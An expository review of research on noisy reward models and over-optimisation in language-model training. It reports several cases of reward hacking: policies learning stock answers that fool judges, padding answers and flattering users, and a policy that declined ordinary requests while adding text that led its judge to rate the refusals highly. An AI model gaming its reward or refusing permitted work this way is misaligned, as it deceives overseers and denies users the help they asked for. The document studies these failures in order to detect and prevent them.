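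An answer whose proxy score is $p$ above average has an expected gold reward of $r^2p$. The proxy scores have a standard deviation of $1/r$, so the highest of $N$ scores averages $m_N/r$, where $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{gold reward of the best-of-}N\text{ answer} = r\,m_N.$$

A perfect reward model would achieve $m_N$, so the noisy one keeps a fraction $r$ of the ideal gain. The score gap between two answers has the same correlation with their gold gap, and two bell-curve variables with correlation $r$ have the same sign with probability

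$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

| Accuracy | Share of ideal gain kept | Gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations | KL divergence for the same gain in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 45% | 0.80 | 4.9 times |
| 75% | 71% | 1.25 | 2 times |
| 85% | 89% | 1.57 | 1.3 times |
| 100% | 100% | 1.77 | 1 |

A 75% accurate reward model would keep only half of the gain if it were as likely to err on obvious pairs as on close ones. It keeps 71% here because its errors fall mostly on close pairs, where choosing the worse answer loses little quality. Extra samples can also make up for noise, but a developer with a 65% accurate model needs about 200 answers to match what a 75% accurate one achieves with 16.

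The last column applies to the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$. That policy raises the average gold reward by $1/\lambda$ regardless of the noise, but it also shifts towards answers whose reward is too high by chance, which raises the KL divergence to $1/(2r^2\lambda^2)$. Unlike random flips, which shrink the average reward gap, this kind of noise doesn't change the gap but makes the policy move further for the same improvement.

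In this model, the gold reward never falls, however hard the developer optimises, because $r^2p$ always rises with $p$. Something else must have caused the fall that OpenAI saw with human labellers and that Gao and colleagues later fitted with curves.

### Rare, enormous errors

One possible source of the harm is heavy-tailed error, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that with such errors a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its gold reward stays at its starting level.

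The policy does this by occasionally writing an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. Suppose the reward model overrates 0.2% of the policy's answers by 1,000 points or more, and the rest are as before. The average proxy reward then rises by at least about 2. If such answers made up a share $q$ of the starting policy's output, the KL divergence is about $0.002 \times \ln(0.002/q)$.

| Chance of an error larger than $t$ | Type of tail | Approximate KL divergence |
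|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ | Heavy | 0.03 |
| $e^{-t}$ | Light | 2 |
| $e^{-t^2/2}$ | Light | 1,000 |

A KL penalty hardly discourages the policy from exploiting heavy-tailed reward errors. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and gold reward has no upper limit, gold reward grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

The heavy-tail theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and a real training run may never find it. Capping the reward rules it out. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also look light-tailed. They had Starling 7B score 16,000 answers by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the best of these sequences in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02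 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't exclude rare enormous errors, but such errors probably don't explain ordinary over-optimisation.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Kwa and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to errors that depend on the quality of the answer. These errors can do harm even when they are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, gold rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Answers within one standard deviation of the average receive a random error with standard deviation 2, and the rest receive none. Answers that score above 1 have an average gold reward of about 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only about 0.32, because very high scores go almost entirely to ordinary answers with large positive errors.

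Errors tied to features of the answer may not always do more harm than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. They trained reward models on comparisons between two stretches of behaviour, with 10% to 40% of the labels reversed. In some runs they chose which labels to reverse uniformly at random, and in others they targeted particular pairs, such as those with similar movements or nearly equal predicted rewards.

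The clearest exception comes from CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters labeled the pairs and got 46% of them wrong, yet the resulting policy earned a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when Li and colleagues reversed the same share of labels at random (values nearer zero are better). Most of the vision-language model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, so the reward model still learned to tell an upright pole from a falling one. Similarly, with 40% of labels wrong, a walking robot earned a return of 360 when the errors fell on similar movements and 120 when they were random.

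Most of the evidence, however, suggests that targeted errors do more harm than uniform ones. Across three walking and running tasks and eight kinds of targeted noise, targeted errors gave a lower return than uniform errors in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% error rate and in 16 of 24 at 40%. Even in CartPole, two larger vision-language models made far fewer errors but did worse than uniform noise at the same error rates. Li and colleagues ran each model only once, though, and they used a training method designed to filter out uniform noise, which favours the uniform condition.

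The distinction between close and obvious pairs doesn't fully explain which errors do harm. Reversing the labels on the pairs that the reward model found hardest to separate was often very damaging. In a running task with 40% of labels wrong, the return fell to 2, compared with 309 for uniform noise. A person who can't tell two answers apart will guess and be right half the time, but this noise reverses every such pair, so it consistently trains the reward model to get fine distinctions wrong.

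### Which answers gain probability

These results concern the size and location of errors. Shang and colleagues also consider whether the policy is likely to write the misjudged answers. In the simplest version of their model, each possible answer $y$ has its own adjustable score inside the policy, called a logit, and training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

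where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An answer receives an upward push only if it scores above the average, and the push is proportional to how often the policy already writes it.

Shang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with five answers: one excellent answer with a gold reward of 1, one mediocre answer with 0.8 and three bad answers with −1 each. In one version, the policy initially writes the excellent answer 5% of the time, the mediocre answer 50% of the time and each bad answer 15% of the time, so its average reward is 0.

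If the policy trains on the gold reward, the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the excellent one only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the mediocre answer's rapid gain at first makes the excellent answer less likely. The policy then concentrates on the mediocre answer and earns almost 0.8 on average, with little left to learn from because nearly all its answers are the same.

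If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward drops to −0.9. The excellent answer is then 1.9 above average and receives a push of 0.095, while every other answer receives a downward push, so the excellent answer gains probability from the start. In the experiments, the policy reached the excellent answer much sooner with this error than without it, and the difference was larger when that answer was rarer at the start.

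The example also complicates the idea that reward variance determines the speed of training. Under the starting policy, the gold reward has a variance of 0.82 and the faulty reward only 0.19. Training on the gold reward is still slower, because its variance collapses once the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors by their effect on the gold reward.

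| Reward error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer outscores the best answer | Harmful: the policy can learn to write the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy moves past it sooner |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Benign, unless the answer is one of the best |
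| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign |

The theorem behind the last entry applies only if the misjudged answers start with a very small probability, and the limit on that probability shrinks exponentially as training continues. An error on a rare answer may therefore be harmless in a short run but matter in a long one, which fits the finding that over-optimisation appears late.

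The theorem on beneficial errors is also limited, because it assumes that making one answer more likely doesn't help the model produce any other. A language model that learns to write a decent essay has usually learned something about writing an excellent one. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre and excellent answers are similar enough, rewarding the mediocre one may be necessary for reaching the excellent one. If learning the two answers requires opposing changes to the network, rewarding the mediocre one delays reaching the excellent one even longer.

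They tested the idea on a language model by adding two formatting instructions to ordinary chat prompts. Qwen3-1.7B received either half a point for each instruction it followed or one point only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at first, half points could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. The all-or-nothing reward could teach both, but in about half the runs it taught neither, because the policy too rarely produced an answer that followed both. Developers face the same dilemma with a rubric that awards points for each criterion.

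### Harm-aware accuracy

If some wrong rankings do no harm, a measure of accuracy that ignores them should predict results better. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy. For a pair with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it counts the reward model as correct if

$$r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y^-) < \max\big\{\,r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y^+),\;\bar r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)\,\big\},$$

where $\bar r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)$ is the average proxy reward of ten answers that the policy wrote to the prompt. Overrating the rejected answer therefore counts as an error only if its score reaches the policy's average. The same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for every policy.

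In the test with 13 reward models and four policies, harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. The next table shows how much of the best available gain a developer loses by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy.

| Policy | Loss when choosing by accuracy | Loss when choosing by harm-aware accuracy |
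|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 3% |

The reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy was the best one for both Llama policies. For OLMo-2-1B, it was worse than the one with the highest ordinary accuracy, though the top two reward models for this policy differed by only one prompt in 500. For Qwen3-1.7B, the two measures were nearly identical, probably because this policy had no chat training and its answers scored so low that few rejected answers scored below their average.

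The measure also failed to predict the worst outcome. The InternLM2 reward model ruined Llama-3.2-1B, yet its harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that improved the policy. The measure is computed on a fixed set of answers before training, so it can't detect a bad answer that the policy learns to write later. Weighting each pair by how likely the policy was to write its answers didn't consistently help either.

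### Flaws that a policy finds and exploits

A developer who fears reward hacking would like to know in advance which flaw the policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted this for maths problems with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. They studied 14 known types of stock answer that contain no solution but that some judges accept as correct. For each type they calculated what they call its exposure:

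$$\text{exposure} = N \times (\text{share of the policy's answers of this type}) \times (\text{judge's false-positive rate on it}),$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, here 256. Exposure is thus the number of wrongly rewarded answers of that type that the policy can expect in each step. A type that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that makes up 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of only 0.7.

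The policy Lyu and colleagues used, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote stock answers on its own in just 19 of about 175,000 responses. So they fine-tuned it on data that included these answers at different rates, then ran 36 GRPO experiments with seven judges. In 12 of the experiments, the policy came to exploit a flaw. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2.

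Exploitation of an error type began after the policy had produced a few hundred wrongly rewarded answers of that type, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began. In the main runs, the policy did not begin exploiting any type with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 training steps.

Accuracy was a poor guide to how often the policy would exploit a judge. The policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3% on the policy's ordinary answers) in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. The more accurate judge was also much easier to fool with stock answers, but this weakness barely affected its accuracy because the policy rarely wrote such answers.

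The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems. A wrongly accepted answer gets a larger advantage when most of the other answers in its GRPO group fail. Each accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of the group, compared with 0.7 if it accepts 65%. An exploit also has to score above the group's average to be reinforced, as in the analysis by Shang and colleagues. In one run, the predicted exploit, a stock answer, never spread. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall.

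Blocking one flaw may only lead the policy to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that had dominated an earlier run, a different one became dominant, 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. Exposure is also measured at the start, so it doesn't predict later changes. Once one kind of stock answer fills most of each group, another kind can displace it if the judge accepts the new kind more often.

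These results come from maths tasks with a single small policy and deliberately planted exploits. In chat, the habits that reward models overrate occur naturally. Every assistant sometimes writes long or agreeable answers, so even a slight preference for them in the reward model produces many undeserved rewards.

### Length and flattery

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score as the sum of the gold reward, a bias and random noise. The biases it lists include verbosity, flattery and an answer's assurances about its own quality. It defines reward hacking as training that raises the average bias instead of the gold reward.

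A small illustrative model shows how this works for length. Give each answer a quality $q$ and a length $l$, measured from the starting policy's typical length, and let both follow independent standard bell curves. Suppose that answers are best at the typical length, so the gold reward is $q - 0.4\,l^2$, but the reward model likes longer answers and computes $q + 0.5\,l$. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ then raises average quality by $1/\lambda$ and average length by $0.5/\lambda$, and the gold reward changes by

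$$\frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{0.1}{\lambda^2}.$$

| $1/\lambda$ | Change in proxy reward | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.5 | +1.6 |
| 5 | +6.25 | +2.5 |
| 8 | +10 | +1.6 |
| 10 | +12.5 | 0 |
| 12 | +15 | −2.4 |

The reward model ranks about 83% of the starting policy's answer pairs correctly. A reward model with the same accuracy but purely random errors would keep improving the policy indefinitely. With the length bias, the gold reward peaks and then falls, because extra length does almost no harm at first but a great deal as answers get much longer. At the peak, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's new answers is only about 51%, and beyond it the reward model is wrong more often than right. Something similar happened in OpenAI's early summarisation experiments.

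A length adjustment like the one in Nemotron-Cascade 2 can offset the $0.5\,l$ term, but a flat penalty would under-reward long answers to questions that need them.

Flattery is harder to correct because a program can't count it the way it counts words. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

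OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked useful separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A small change in weighting can be enough to make the combined reward favor flattery. Suppose the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the user-feedback reward adds 2. Flattery then lowers the combined reward by 0.1 points if user feedback has 30% of the weight, but raises it by 0.2 if user feedback has 40%.

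The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results. The trial couldn't have resolved the testers' concern, because it relied on the same kind of user approval that favoured agreeable answers in training. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings, so the case is stronger evidence that a reward can go wrong in this way than of how much each change contributed.

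### Reward hacking under rubrics

Rubrics should reduce the reward for flattery and padding, because they replace an overall impression with specific criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on open-ended medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the answers on the same criteria.

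Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones, judged by the panel's majority verdict. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly passed about 5% of each. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the last checkpoint, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Questions | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
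|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Scientific | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Scientific | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that wrongly passes one criterion in ten on ordinary answers can therefore be wrong about most of the new credit it gives a policy. The share of false credit may have risen partly because the policy ran out of criteria it could actually meet, which would raise the share even if the amount of false credit stayed the same. But the answers did get worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge to a similar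 degree.

The judges' mistakes were of three kinds. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as making one of two required points. In 35%, it credited something the answer had left unstated, such as the required reason for a claim. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy evidently produced more of the vague, partly complete answers that judges already tended to overrate, and didn't need to find a new way to exploit the judges.

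A developer who can't afford a panel of strong judges may be able to detect the problem from the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers given the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those answers without it. This gap narrowed while the panel's scores were rising. When the weak judge provided the reward, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, although the weak judge's scores kept rising.

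A strong judge still can't penalise a fault that the rubric omits. Judges given the rubric rated the policy trained with the strong judge higher than the original model, but strong judges without the rubric rated the original higher. After training, the policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded including some piece of information, so adding claims was a reliable way to raise the score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that gains on such criteria coincided with longer answers, more claims per answer and lower overall ratings, though they describe this evidence as correlational.

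## Whether simulated graders and maths tasks tell us about chat quality

Most controlled experiments on reward noise use either maths or programming problems, where an answer key or a set of tests supplies the true reward, or simulated chat, where a gold model supplies it. *Checking the Checkers* surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers. Of the 46 that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. It is an open question how far findings from this work apply to the quality of a chat assistant.

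### Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

Before their HelpSteer3 experiments, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on maths problems from a pool of 57,000 and flipped all the rewards for a random share of the questions. On MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, the policy's score rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9% without flips and 72.0% with 40% flips. At 50%, where the rewards contain no information, training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-3B tolerated 40% flips too, though it learned more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than either, and its score fell to zero at 30% flips.

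In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang corrupted the answer key instead. They started with an existing dataset whose recorded answers were supposed to be mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but eight of the 20 they checked were right. They then screened the whole set with GPT-5 models and manual checks and removed 16% of it, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

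Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on answer keys containing different mixtures of right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and they found no harmless level of noise. When the key was entirely wrong, the policy did about as well as one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. Five modified training algorithms, some designed for noisy rewards, did not recover the lost accuracy.

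They also studied mistakes people had made in a task that turns questions into database queries. Of the 600 training examples they sampled, 372 contained errors. Across five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, policies trained on the original examples were 6 to 12 points less accurate than policies trained on corrected ones.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with short Python problems. Each problem had three tests, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results for a random share of the prompts. With clean rewards, Qwen3 8B rose from 0.487 to an average of 0.890 across two late evaluations. With up to 20% of prompts inverted, it finished within one percentage point of that average.

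The table compares losses from the three studies. A point is one percentage point of accuracy or 0.01 of test reward.

| Task and policy | Noise | Loss against clean training | Score compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen-2.5-7B | Rewards flipped for 40% of questions | 3.8 points | Peak |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10% of recorded answers wrong | 1.5 points | After three passes |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All recorded answers wrong | 9.8 points | After three passes |
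| Code, Qwen3 8B | Rewards flipped for 30% of prompts | 2.0 points | Average of two late evaluations |
| Code, Qwen3 8B | Rewards flipped for 40% of prompts | 8.3 points | Peak |

### Why the results seem to conflict

The maths results are closer to each other than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues rewarded one policy only for using reasoning phrases, and its score peaked at 70.2%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the peak by only 5.6 points, and flipping 40% of those rewards removed 3.8 points, about two-thirds of that gain. Most of the improvement from 5% therefore didn't depend on correct rewards, and some of it probably came from learning to finish an answer in the expected format.

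The same applies to the corrupted answer keys. Training with an entirely wrong key works about as well as rewarding the format, so correct answers were worth roughly 9 points on MATH-500. With half the key wrong, the modified algorithms ended 3 to 7 points below clean training, depending on the test. Lv and colleagues called the loss small relative to the whole improvement from training, while Zhu and Kang called it destructive relative to clean training.

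The same noise rate also has different effects in the two designs. A flip rewards every wrong answer to a question, whereas a wrong key rewards only one. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time, one popular wrong answer 20% of the time and other wrong answers the remaining 40%. If half the questions have their rewards flipped, right and wrong answers both earn 0.5 on average and the policy learns nothing. If half the keys list the popular wrong answer, right answers still earn 0.5 on average, but wrong ones earn only 0.17.

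Wrong answer keys do harm in a different way, by rewarding the same wrong answer every time the policy returns to a problem. In these experiments, that was an answer the policy already tended to give. Zhu and Kang found that average rewards during training were 149% higher with the wrong key than with the right one, because the policy easily rediscovered its old mistakes.

In the code experiments, by contrast, Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time. The training set had only 374 problems, so with 48 prompts per step, the policy trained on each problem about 33 times in 260 steps. At a flip rate of 30%, more than 99% of problems would have had correct rewards most of the time. At 40%, about one problem in eight would have had wrong rewards most of the time, which may help explain the sharp drop.

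*Checking the Checkers* attributes most of the disagreement to the difference between random flips and wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. That difference can't explain all of it, because Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also replaced correct answers with the policy's most common wrong one in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, and results stayed close to clean training in most settings with up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong answers, while Llama models in the same subjects and a Qwen model on graph puzzles got worse from 50%. If some of the substituted answers were right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, the true noise rates were lower.

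The base model matters at least as much as the kind of noise. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama fitted wrong answers almost as fast as right ones, which suggests that it was memorising them. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. After that, it could improve even when 70% of the answers in reinforcement learning were wrong. Llama's usual weakness under noise therefore comes largely from its earlier training.

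Some Qwen results are also doubtful because the model had probably seen many of the test problems before. According to a study cited in *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning may therefore help Qwen recall solutions, and a noisy reward could do that nearly as well as a clean one.

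Training length also varied. The flipped-reward results of Lv and colleagues cover 150 steps of 128 questions each, so the policy probably saw no question twice. Zhu and Kang made three passes over their data, roughly 600 steps, which gave the policy more chances to learn the wrong answers. The training algorithm can also make the effect of noise larger than it needs to be. El Mansouri and colleagues reported large losses from separate flips, but they had left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. Restoring it raised a noisy run's score by about 6 points.

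Finally, a peak score doesn't show whether performance later declined. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without noise, it peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505. With 10% flips, its peak was slightly lower, at 0.651, but its final score was higher, at 0.542. Most of the noisy Qwen runs were also evaluated twice as often as the original clean ones, which gave them more chances to record a high peak.

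Even the averages from late in training are uncertain. For Qwen3 8B at 20% flips, the 95% interval for the difference from clean training runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The interval reflects variation between training runs but not the choice of test problems, and there were only 90 problems.

### What changes in chat

Maths rewards usually mark an answer as either right or wrong, so marking a right answer wrong, or the reverse, is always a large error. Chat rewards are scores on a scale, so many errors are small. But answers to the same chat prompt nearly always get slightly different scores, so errors affect almost every update.

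Lv and colleagues suggest that policies tolerate flipped rewards because a response with a wrong final answer often contains useful reasoning. That may well be true of long calculations, but a chat answer rewarded for flattering the user or repeating itself contains no correct method for the policy to learn.

The more important difference is that chat errors depend on style, so a policy can learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* describes an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues that tests such errors. When the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the policy's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. These errors resemble a chat reward model's biases more closely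 than random flips do, although real biases are usually weaker and take longer to exploit.

Chat also has no answer key to show when quality is falling. In one of their code experiments, Plesner and colleagues replaced the test results with a language model's guesses about which tests each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the policy finished at 0.869, close to clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. The researchers could detect this decline because they also ran the programs. A developer training a model to give career advice would have only the rising scores and another judge's opinion.

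### When the gold model is wrong too

In the synthetic design, the proxy learns from the gold model's labels and therefore tends to learn its biases. Those biases then don't count as errors, because the experiment measures success by the gold score. A simple model shows how much they can inflate the result. Let $q$ be an answer's true quality, let the gold score be $g=q+b$, and let the proxy score be $p=g+e$, where the bias $b$ and the proxy's additional error $e$ are independent of quality and of each other. If all three follow bell curves, then for best-of-N

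$$\frac{\text{gain in true quality}}{\text{gain in gold score}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}=r^2,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between gold score and true quality. The same ratio holds for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If the gold model has a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, only about half of the measured improvement is real.

The ratio doesn't depend on $e$, so it is the same for every proxy trained on the same gold model. Under these assumptions, a simulated experiment would exaggerate the gains but still rank noise levels correctly, which gives some support to the synthetic design. The argument fails when proxies share the gold model's biases to different degrees, as may have happened when a Skywork gold model favoured Skywork proxies. It also fails when the policy finds answers that break the relationship between gold score and quality.

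Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered the second problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the language model GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge for general chat prompts, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 examples it had labelled. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The team then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

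With judges that scored immediately, the gold score rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models, but it kept rising with the reasoning judges, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. The reasoning judges had not solved over-optimisation, although the scores alone suggested that they had. The team read more than 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, and in all of them the policy declined an ordinary request and added text that led the judge to rate the refusal as the right response.

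The gold judge kept giving these answers high scores even after the team rewrote its instructions to prevent this. The problem also went undetected on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, which has different prompts, compares answers in pairs and uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing section, ahead of several leading models of the time. The two judges come from the same company and may share weaknesses, but the result shows that changing the judge, prompts and format isn't always enough to expose bad answers.

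A judge's agreement with the gold judge also didn't predict how policies trained with it would turn out. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, one reasoning judge scored 89.3, and a judge that gave its scores immediately, using a rubric, reached 89.7. Policies trained with the first got very high gold scores, while the gold scores of those trained with the second rose and then collapsed. The 200-step HelpSteer3 runs ended well before the point where Liu and colleagues saw the sudden change.

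### How well LLM judges agree with people

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong LLM judges agreed with people on more than 80% of general chat comparisons, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Later work showed that agreement depends on the task and the human raters' expertise. Judges also tend to favour their own writing and text in a familiar style.

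Recent results vary just as much. *RAVEL* (2026) found that a judge agreed with trained annotators on 88% to 92% of pairs of model-written texts across four kinds of writing task. But the judge could consult a high-quality reference text, which chat prompts rarely come with. On the task of writing a complete text, the reference raised agreement by 36 points, which implies agreement of only about 56% without it.

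In *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about groups of people, experts scored 100 open-ended answers without knowing which model had written them. Their scores had a correlation of 0.76 with GPT-5's scores, 0.71 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.68 with Gemini-3-pro's. If the experts' scores were true quality and one of these judges served as the gold model, then by the formula above, between 46% and 58% of a measured gain would be real. Inconsistency in the experts' scoring lowers the correlations, so the true share could be higher.

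Researchers often use smaller judges to save money, but *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the best-known studies of large judges don't establish that small ones are equally reliable. Small judges can be highly consistent and still agree poorly with people. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (November 2026) describes systematic deviations from human ratings even in the best judges.

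A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can still have a large bias. Suppose that people prefer each of two assistants half the time and that one writes longer answers. If the judge's disagreements with people are random, both assistants win half the comparisons. If all the disagreements favour the longer answers, the assistant that writes them wins 70% and loses 30%, a net win rate of 40% with no advantage in quality. That is more than the 25-point gap in the HelpSteer3 experiment, so the students' ratings there were an important check on GPT-4o.

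The choice of grader can also favour one of the conditions being compared. When Zhang and colleagues used true/false verdicts, policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge scored higher than those trained with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-OSS-20B is the stronger judge, which may fully explain the result. But it also comes from the same family as the final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and the two may favour similar responses.

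Adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In one study cited in *Checking the Checkers*, nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. In another, a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A grader that worked well on the starting policy may therefore miss errors once training has improved the policy.

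Human ratings avoid some of these problems, but they are scarce. Only three students checked the HelpSteer3 results, and the 12,190 votes that Frick and colleagues collected were on models trained with DPO rather than reinforcement learning. People can also reward flattery, as OpenAI's users did, so raters need enough time and knowledge to check an answer.

### An experiment that could settle the question

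A better experiment would start from one strong reward model and add known errors to its scores during chat training. The reward model's own errors would remain, but they would be the same in every run, so any difference between runs would come from the added errors.

The experimenter could then compare random and systematic errors at equal accuracy. They would treat the original scores as true quality and assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Adding independent errors with the same standard deviation as the scores then gives an accuracy of 75%, by the accuracy formula for noisy scores. Errors about twice as large give 65%, and errors half as large give 85%. In the random condition, each answer would get an error that is drawn once and then kept. In the systematic condition, the error would be a multiple of the answer's length, scaled to the same standard deviation. If length is unrelated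 to quality at the start, both reward models have the same initial accuracy. Another version could use agreeableness instead of length.

The experiment should vary reward variance separately, for example by moving the scores of typical answers closer together while keeping their order. This lowers the variance without changing accuracy. Multiplying every score by the same number is not enough, because the optimisers that developers normally use largely cancel a change of scale. The runs should not use GRPO's normalisation, which would undo part of the change.

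Three accuracy levels, two kinds of error and two levels of variance make 12 conditions, and a baseline without added errors makes 13. Running each four times would take 52 runs per policy. At about 64 GPU-hours per run, as in the code experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the total would be about 3,300 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues' full runs with a reasoning judge took about 7,700 GPU-hours each, which would bring the total to about 400,000, so a reward model that outputs a single number is the practical choice for a first test.

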